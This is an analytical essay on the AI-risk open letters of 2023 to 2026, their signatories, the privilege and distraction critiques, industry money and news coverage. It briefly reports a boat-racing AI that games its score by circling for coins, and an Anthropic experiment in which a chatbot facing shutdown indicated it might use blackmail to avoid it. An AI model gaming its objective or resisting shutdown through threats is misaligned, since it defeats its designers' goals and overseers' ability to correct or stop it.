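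Nearly all the signatories worried that nobody understood how the most powerful models worked. This is a central concern of AI safety, so their reasons were not simply those of AI ethics researchers. Barto said that specifying a goal is a problem because a system finds whatever best satisfies the objective its designers wrote down, and they can't know beforehand what that will be. The students give the example of a racing game in which an AI told to maximise its score drives in circles collecting coins and never finishes the course. A much more powerful system with the same flaw could do serious damage even if it didn't cause human extinction.

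A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that the present danger took priority, but he was also one of three people who mentioned regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

### How much the interviews prove

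This was a university course paper and was not peer reviewed. About a quarter of the people the students wrote to responded, and the 37 contributions amount to roughly 3% of the 1,100 or so names on the letter by 28 March. MIT is overrepresented. All the participants approved how the paper presented them, and most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, a month after the critics' replies. Some signatories may therefore have played down the apocalyptic parts of the letter after seeing how people reacted.

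The results also shouldn't be extended to the tens of thousands of people who signed later, few of whom were experts FLI had approached, or to those who signed the extinction statement. Someone worried about jobs could sign the pause letter, which mentions jobs, but would have little reason to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction.

Even a small, biased sample can refute the claim that the signatories were one group with one agenda, because it takes only a few clear exceptions, such as Winfield, Vardi and Reiner. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recalls that detractors accused notable signatories of trying to "moat out" their competitors, or shut them out of the market. That might describe Musk, but it doesn't fit Winfield, a semi-retired professor of robot ethics with no market to protect. Mitchell's charge of ignoring active harms doesn't fit Winfield either. *Measuring the Machine*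 also groups the pause letter and the extinction statement together as "the Pause letters", although only the first asked for a pause.

The interviews also partly support the critics. If the experts who made the letter credible cared most about misinformation, jobs and corporate power, then its language about nonhuman minds replacing us described their views poorly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did mention propaganda and lost jobs in the letter, but readers could not have learned from it that some supporters were angry about the treatment of content moderators. FLI said in its FAQ that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, which was honest but unlikely to reach many readers.

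FLI wasn't solely responsible for this. Struckman and Kupiec observed that the public had heard the views of only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, while almost nobody paid attention to the rest. Critics who focused on Musk helped draw attention away from Winfield.

The study also weakens the case for citing the number of signatures on the pause letter as evidence that thousands of experts fear extinction, because some of the earliest and best-qualified signatories evidently did not fear it.

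### Counting the signatories

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the pause letter's signatories by gender, country or employer. FLI's tally of chief executives and professors comes closest, but "chief executive" covers both the head of a large technology company and the founder of a three-person start-up. A count of the early list would also have included people who never signed. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, Yann LeCun of Meta found his name on the list and wrote, "Nope. I did not sign this letter."

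Struckman and Kupiec thank 27 contributors by name, nearly all of whom have first names that are usually men's. This is consistent with the word "men" in Crawford's phrase "affluent white men", though names are an imperfect guide to gender and other contributors stayed anonymous. The extinction statement's signatories seem to have been mostly academics.

For comparison, the 2026 survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had a panel of 272 AI risk experts, who are not the signatories of either document. Of these, 68% are men and 26% are women. Among those with a recorded region, 79% are from North America or Europe, and only two are from Africa. Nine work for a frontier AI company. Fewer than half listed AI pursuing its own goals as an area of expertise, while 57% listed failures of governance. The imbalance therefore seems common across AI risk research and may not be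 limited to people who fear extinction.

Opinion surveys have found that women are more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause. So even if a proper count showed that most signatories were men, it wouldn't follow that most people who share their worry are men.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

FLI released another statement on 22 October 2025, much shorter than the pause letter and with a wider range of signatories. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. TIME reported that FLI had kept the wording minimal to attract a diverse group, and that more than 700 people had signed when it announced the statement.

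Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also lists the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom FLI had recruited to reach Donald Trump's supporters. Other signatories were Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and the musician will.i.am. Tegmark told O'Brien that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds two American evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

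The number of signatures grew quickly. One copy of the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another FLI page lists 134,015. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is an FLI ally, but its description is plausible, at least for politics, religion and occupation.

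It is much less convincing on wealth and status. A duke, a duchess, a billionaire and a former president are not technologists, but they all have wealth or high status. FLI's announcement lists nobody as a representative of data workers, benefit claimants or people whom police have wrongly arrested because of software. The preamble mentions lost jobs, civil liberties and dignity before extinction, but it does not mention discrimination. FLI had answered the charge that only technologists were worried, but had mostly not addressed Whittaker's complaint about whose harms count.

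The poll that FLI released with the statement is better evidence about ordinary people. In it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, since people who didn't choose the status quo may be undecided. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but even a share well below 64% would be far too many people to call a technological elite.

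The charge of regulatory capture is also harder to make against this statement than against the earlier ones. O'Brien recalls that in 2023 Musk was quietly founding an AI company while he called on others to pause. This time Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign, and none appears among the names FLI publicised. TIME found one current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, among the signatories. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sounded rather like FLI's earlier critics when he told the magazine that "a small number of very wealthy companies" were building these systems against the wishes of far more people. The statement's demand for public support would, at least in principle, give those people a say.

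Most of the prominent objections were not about privilege. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by the signatory Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the response from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, because a ban would need a global body with essentially unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger. Sriram Krishnan, who was then advising the White House on AI, agreed. Tegmark replied that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to regulate. That is true, but it is more an objection to carrying out a ban than to wanting one. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), by a technology enthusiast, called the proposed ban "misguided and potentially dangerous".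 These critics thought FLI was asking for too much restraint, whereas Stochastic Parrots had argued for restraint on different things.

Gebru, Bender and Whittaker do not seem to have made a widely reported reply to the statement, but the privilege critique continued. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against", and names Altman and Musk. This fairly describes some signatories in 2023, but not Robinson or Benanti. O'Sullivan also thinks the idea spread because effective altruists, who try to do the most good by calculation, gave it money and access to government. Adding signatories doesn't rebut that argument. If he is right, Robinson and Benanti may have joined late in a campaign whose priorities other people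 had already set.

At least one later appeal recruited no more widely. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people should heed. A critic could reply that the rivals would all benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down together, especially if their own staff helped to design it.

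## Whether a speaker's privilege or interest counts against a warning

Whether AI is on course to kill everyone depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and the signatories' wealth is not evidence about either. Even if the critics had been right about every signatory in 2023, and all of them were rich men with shares in AI companies and nothing to fear from biased software, AI could still have been either deadly or harmless.

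Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and some versions of the privilege critique come close to it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) sets out the charges that AI ethics researchers have made against people working on AI alignment. One is that elites focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it has hurt everybody else. This could explain why they worry about extinction, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

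Questions about the speaker can still be reasonable. It depends on whether the speaker has offered anything besides their own word.

### A warning about a dam

Suppose a woman who owns a dam-repair company and lives in one of the best houses in a valley town tells the town council that the dam above them could burst and drown everyone. The council would be foolish to infer from her business that the dam is safe. If she supplies measurements, other engineers can check them, and what she stands to earn hardly matters.

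If she supplies no measurements, only a letter from her and others in her trade saying that the dam is dangerous, the council has to judge how likely they would be to send it if the dam were safe. The council might start by thinking there is a 5% chance that the dam is unsafe. A careful independent inspector might raise the alarm about 80% of unsafe dams and 4% of safe ones. An alarm from that inspector should raise the council's estimate to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04), or about 51%. If the repair company raises the alarm about 80% of unsafe dams and 40% of safe ones, its letter should raise the estimate only to about 10%. If it sends the letter to every town with a dam, the estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall, because the company's interest isn't evidence that the dam is safe.

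Where she lives also affects what she notices. A leaking sewer has been making children ill in a poor part of town for years, and she has never mentioned it because she never goes there. The council should therefore ask other people what is wrong with the town, but her silence about the sewer is not evidence about the dam.

The extinction statement had signatures but no argument, so people were right to ask who had signed it and what they had to gain. Those questions matter much less for Bengio's FAQ, because he gave his reasons in it.

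Some signatures are also stronger evidence than others. A chief executive might sign whether or not extinction was likely, if the publicity was good for business. A professor with no company has less to gain, though grants and fame are still incentives. The number of signatures overstates the evidence too, since people who read the same books and talk to each other haven't reached their views independently.

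Testimony is more persuasive when the speaker gives something up to offer it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning from Anthropic because, he said, both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

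### What a narrow group overlooks

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to measure what safety researchers leave out. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics research. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

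Part of this result comes from the definitions. The models had to put each paper in exactly one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as a safety paper. Safety papers could still have mentioned race in passing, but almost none did. The counts don't show why. Safety researchers may never think of the subject, or they may leave it to colleagues in ethics because it is outside their own specialty.

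That excuse works less well for companies, because a company can't leave discrimination by its own product to another field. Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which they must act, and according to Silva and Oduro these mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions because their frameworks cover discrimination. Other companies may deal with it in a different document.

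Some omissions are deliberate. Silva and Oduro quote a 2023 exchange in which the news programme Democracy Now! asked Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He had evidently noticed the other issues and ranked them below extinction, so pointing them out would not have changed his mind.

Including a wider range of people would help correct real oversights. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a fellowship in Berkeley that teaches content creators to cover the dangers of AI. One fellow, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and makes videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room," she said. She added that many people outside that room were starting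 to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way".

### The case that companies gain

Ryan Calo, who wrote with Crawford in 2016, argued that the extinction statement served the industry in a 2023 essay that The Wire Science republished. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely afraid. But he saw reasons why their fear would suit AI companies:

- **It is cheap.** Reducing bias, surveillance or job losses takes staff and money. Calo expected action on extinction to consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.
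- **It is good marketing.** A technology that could end humanity sounds like one that no business can afford to ignore.
- **It can weaken regulation.** If AI is that powerful, politicians may decide that they can't let China get ahead through too little investment or too many rules. Altman signed the statement, but had also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome.

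A frightened government may also turn to the companies for help with the rules, which would give them an opening for regulatory capture.

This explains how companies could benefit from the warnings, but it doesn't show that they did. Finding that out requires looking at what companies and governments do.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation. The team drew up the list from earlier research and from the discussions of seven experts, who met weekly for over ten months to discuss news reports.

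| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take industry jobs, or the reverse |
| Market influence | 4 | Using a monopoly to set standards |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hyping products, playing down harms, posing as a guardian of safety |

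They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. Only 11 of the articles contained none.

These figures can't show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues explicitly disclaim any attempt to measure it. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had put together on capture. Lobbying appears in 40% of those, but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters. The Reuters articles were about AI regulation and dated from around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, so they are not a sample of ordinary news either.

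The categories also leave a lot to judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled these differences by discussion and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. This makes the final count more careful, but it doesn't make the definitions clearer. Some of the mechanisms aren't capture in the usual sense of shaping rules. For example, a company that disregards copyright law is breaking an existing rule.

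The study is good at showing the variety of methods and the arguments that accompany them. Hype and posing as a guardian of safety are close to what critics suspected in 2023, but the most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). A company that wants to make either argument has little reason to frighten the public about extinction. To show that the warnings led to capture, someone would have to trace a particular rule from a company's proposal into law and find that it hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself.

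### The case against, and the money since 2023

One objection to treating the warnings as marketing is that many signatories had nothing to sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. They add that tobacco and energy executives have typically played down the risks of their products. Warning of extinction would therefore be an unusual way to promote a product.

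Critics have interests too. Large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm and employ many of the organisers and participants, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge in a paper for one of those conferences. Bender and Hanna have a financial interest in selling their book. These interests don't make the critics wrong about biased software, and the same standard should apply to people who fear extinction.

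The industry's later spending is better evidence of what it wanted. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on Leading the Future, a new $100 million network of political action committees that promised to oppose policies "that stifle innovation". Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million jointly with Anna Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive had signed a warning about extinction, and two years later its president was paying to fight strict regulation. This fits Calo's view that the warning required little of its signers, but it fits poorly with the idea that the industry wanted alarm about extinction to produce new rules.

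Anthropic is an exception. By July 2026 it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that advocates AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The total was $40 million by Gage's post-election count. The non-profit's network wants binding rules for the leading developers, including Anthropic. The company may want those rules because they are good or because they would suit it, and the donations aren't enough to tell which.

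Safety advocates were well funded in that election. AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups, some of them funded by teachers' unions. The AI ethics camp, as Gage defines it, spent nothing on campaigns. That supports the critics' complaint about unequal power, even though the two richer sides opposed each other.

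### How the industry adopted the charge

By then, people close to the industry were making the privilege critique themselves. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his theory as one of a $1 billion plot by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

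The funding is real, but it doesn't establish Sacks's claim that propaganda must have changed American opinion. His evidence was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He also said that if some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". Sacks wanted light regulation for discrimination as well as for extinction, so critics of the industry might have recognised the tactic.

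Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology similarly accuse safety advocates, whom they call "doomers", of promoting rules that will favour Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The accusation has some basis, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help the companies. But he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

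The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed three companies: DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Mistral used the argument in its own defence, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that there was a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Gebru or Whittaker could have written that sentence, but Mistral was using it to excuse a bad mark. The worry about companies making these decisions in private may still be justified.

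The index also counts against the idea that FLI works for Musk, formerly one of its main donors. FLI dropped his company, xAI, from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety criticised the company, whose head had signed the center's extinction statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves itself.

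These are versions of the charge that critics made in 2023 about who gains. Rumman Chowdhury, who said that year that AI's builders were presenting themselves as the only people able to deal with the danger, signed the statement. Hendrycks and Tegmark, whose organisations she and others had criticised, also signed. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the signatories also included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes the split as one between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create the company.

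Some critics of AI safety had reached a similar view of Anthropic for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said in 2026 that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thought its first safety policy had already focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. The Center for AI Safety complained instead that Anthropic was not taking such catastrophes seriously enough.

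The statement makes it hard to maintain that leading safety advocates are doing marketing for AI companies. FLI's two most senior figures, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed it although their co-founder Tallinn had invested in Anthropic. But it deserves the same treatment as the extinction statement. It is three sentences long, and its signatories include the heads of other AI companies, who might gain if investors lost faith in Anthropic. Unlike the extinction statement, though, it makes accusations about conduct, which readers can check without trusting the signatories. The organisers support these accusations with specifics in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). One, as Constantin reports, is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Whether that makes a company unsafe is a separate question.

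### The TESCREAL paper

One signatory, Émile Torres, is listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Torres and Gebru wrote the 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their answer, which is that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

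Using this history to argue that AI can't cause extinction would be a clear case of the genetic fallacy. The statistics of correlation are still valid even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed them partly in the service of eugenics. The bundle also includes both people who think AGI will kill everyone and people who want it as soon as possible, so their shared intellectual origins can't show which of them is right.

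But Gebru and Torres were mainly attacking the goal of building AGI. The history of a goal matters more than the history of a forecast, because a forecast can be checked against what happens, while no experiment will show whether AGI is worth wanting. If some of the people who chose the goal ranked human beings by intelligence, that is a good reason to check whether their successors do the same, though it doesn't prove that they do.

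The replies were mostly about whether the TESCREAL bundle exists. Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, objected that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and that Torres takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Seth Lazar, who had criticised the extinction statement himself, called the idea "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical was in the eye of the beholder. The objections are fair in the case of effective altruists who spend their money on malaria nets, but some influential people do hold several of these ideas. Silva and Oduro infer from the TESCREAL history that the neglect of racism in AI safety "is not an accident", but their evidence doesn't establish this,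 because their counts would look the same if the neglect were accidental.

The abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, contains a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, such as translation, because they know what it is supposed to do. Nobody can list everything that a system meant for any task is supposed to do, so Gebru and Torres conclude that AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". This may be slightly too strong, since testers can check a general system for particular dangerous abilities, but passing those checks reveals little about what else it might do. People who fear extinction could also adopt this argument, and its conclusion is much the same as FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence.

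### The distraction claim as a formal argument

Swoboda and colleagues put the distraction claim in the form of an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
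2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI is causing today.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is logically valid, so any fault must lie in its premises. Testing them means asking, for each claimed effect, whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. Executives were already powerful. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and concern about extinction may draw more attention to other risks. They conclude that the claims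 are "largely unsupported", but concede that there could be some distraction.

Their version is harder to defend than it needs to be. A critic needs only one of the four effects, and talk of extinction need only have contributed to it. Calo had a simpler argument. Money and attention are finite, and the extinction statement itself called for a "priority", which implies that some things have to wait. Newsom's veto doesn't refute that argument, but the argument still needs evidence that present harms had to wait, and Calo provided none.

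Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for FLI. This hardly matters for the logic, which any reader can check, but it matters a little more for the choice of examples, since Newsom is a convenient one. Swoboda and his co-authors also discuss a less convenient example, the Bletchley summit, but they regard its emphasis on extreme risks as normal for an international meeting.

### Whether the danger is imaginary

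Some of the strongest language in 2023 depended on the premise that AI beyond human control was a fantasy, which has nothing to do with privilege. Calo saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to one that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". This was a defensible opinion about GPT-4, but it is now largely out of date.

AI systems now solve nearly all the problems in the software test that Hanna dismissed, and companies are openly trying to have AI build better AI. In an Anthropic experiment that The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions, a chatbot facing shutdown indicated that it might use blackmail to prevent it. Outside the laboratory, people have used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to security researchers cited in the AI Now Institute article, to steal data from the Mexican government. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the alarms were "sounding now".

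None of this shows that AI will cause an extinction, and theft by a person using a chatbot is very different from a chatbot acting alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, though it cited no survey. Even if the danger isn't imminent, it could still be real. Critics can still argue that the probability is low or that other problems deserve more money, but they can no longer assume that any time spent on the risk of losing control of AI is wasted.

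Some organisations that work on present harms had already taken this position. In a 2025 position paper, AlgorithmWatch said it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI "as the sole focus", because highly capable models already need urgent governance.

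## Whom news coverage quoted and what it covered

Most people who heard of the critics in 2023 probably heard of them from journalists. Reporters choose whom to quote, so the claim about who gets to speak is partly a claim about the press. News coverage is also one of the few places where anyone can measure how much attention extinction and present harms each received.

### How journalists reported the critics

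On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public, Fortune reported Bender's complaint that FLI seemed to be feeding the hype about AI while claiming to point out its dangers. She and her co-authors had not yet published their reply.

Within days, news outlets were running headlines about the letter's critics, and most described a fight. TechCrunch published Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (2023). Reuters used the word "disown", Fox Business used "slam", and PC Gamer described the letter as "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites". The Star in Malaysia ran a story from the AFP news agency as *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023), and the British trade publication Computing ran *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

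Three of those six headlines name Musk. None of the six names Gebru, Bender or Mitchell, or mentions bias, surveillance or underpaid workers. The closest is TechCrunch's full headline, which includes the critics' charge that the letter "ignores the actual harms".

Outlets in Ghana and the Gulf reprinted the Reuters report, and China's state broadcaster, CGTN, retold it in *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023). Only part of one sentence in the Reuters text is about bias. Most of the rest covers experts' opinions of the letter, its funder and its citations, and nobody harmed by an AI system appears in the report. Reuters was fair to FLI, since it included replies from both Tegmark and Hendrycks. But "disown" overstated the position of Dori-Hacohen, who agreed with some of the letter.

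Fox Business quoted much more of the joint statement, including its complaint about the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies. But neither Fox nor Reuters reported that the four authors wanted rules on transparency and labour. Fox also placed links to its other stories between the paragraphs, one about a technology executive who warned of human extinction and another about the investor Bill Ackman, who thought a pause would help the "bad guys" catch up.

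Critics of the pause letter disagreed with one another, which headlines tended to hide. On 30 March, Fortune (2023) listed five reasons people were mocking the proposed pause, including that China would gain an advantage and that government intervention would set a dangerous precedent. The second objection came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called a moratorium "a terrible idea". Ng thought FLI was asking for too much government intervention, while the Stochastic Parrots authors wanted regulators to do more about existing products.

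The first reports of the extinction statement relied more on its signatories. DW's headline was about top AI executives warning of extinction, and The Independent's was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined the 439-word Independent article, which quoted or cited Hassabis, Altman, Hinton and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever without questioning their intentions. Popular Science was more sceptical, with a headline suggesting that the warning "might be more of the same". Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be unsurprising if the signatories dominated the first day's news and the critics were quoted later.

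By the summer, journalists were treating the disagreement as an established part of the subject. In July, Fortune (2023) wrote that AI had "divided experts on how it will change the planet". In October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) grouped the participants into camps by the words they used, such as "safety", "ethics" or "security", and called the doomsayers' perspective the loudest.

Some of the people making the distraction claim in the press ran AI companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, said in June that debating extinction by superintelligent AI was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace", according to Fortune (2023). Bender might have agreed, though Gomez was building the kind of models she had warned about.

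### Danger in the headlines

Several researchers have carried out content analyses, which means they coded news articles systematically in order to count sources, topics or ways of presenting a subject. The most quoted figure comes from Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They collected 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme:

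| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |
| Journalists' experiments | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |

"Impending danger" is much broader than extinction. Roe and Perkins's examples include a headline about Musk's warning of "annihilation" and another that reads "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Lost jobs were among the harms that many critics wanted newspapers to cover. Roe and Perkins don't say how many of the 248 headlines were about extinction, so the 37% figure can't show that extinction dominated the news.

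Roe and Perkins meant the theme of negative capabilities to cover failures that had already happened. One such headline was about a mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been jailed for bribery. Headlines about future danger outnumbered those about negative capabilities by more than three to one, which gives the critics some support. But the themes were not clearly separated. Roe and Perkins report that The Times had no headlines about negative capabilities, yet one of their three examples of the theme, about a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam, comes from The Times.

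They also found little difference between left- and right-wing papers. Danger was the subject of 47% of the headlines in The Times, 32% in The Guardian and 29% in the Daily Mail, so right-wing papers did not consistently run a higher share of headlines about danger.

The number of headlines grew from 38 in January to 195 in May. It rose from 127 in March to 178 in April, the first full month after the pause letter. Roe and Perkins did not break the themes down by month, so the extra headlines could reflect a wave of alarm set off by FLI or coverage of other topics, such as new products or homework.

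Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, come closer to measuring a change. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings tripled as a share of all labels.

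To identify the danger, two people separately read 400 of these sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from particular misuses that could already harm people, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. As the critics suspected, journalists also wrote more about vague or very broad threats, whose share roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count.

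Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about causes. FLI's letter appeared four months into their second period, so its effect is mixed up with ChatGPT's. They stopped collecting articles the day after the extinction statement was published.

### The people journalists quoted

Horváthová's dissertation bears most directly on the privilege critique, because she looked only at coverage of existential risk. She searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 and found 423 articles. After removing those that matched her keywords by accident, she had 196, from 33 newspapers. Most of these articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. She chose five for close reading.

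All the sources in those five articles were men from the global north. One of the few women mentioned was included because someone had misused her picture. Horváthová also found that the articles rarely explained how an extinction might happen. Typically, the journalist quoted a famous person on the danger and then changed the subject. An article in the Scottish newspaper The Herald, for example, briefly mentioned Rishi Sunak's meeting with AI executives, then turned to disinformation and the prospects for Scotland's life sciences industry.

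Five articles are too few to estimate how often journalists quoted women. If one article in five quoted a woman, a random selection of five would still include no women about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Horváthová also picked her articles to cover a range of themes and stopped when new ones added nothing, so they aren't a random sample. Her selection ends on the day the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so it has almost nothing on how newspapers covered the statement or its critics.

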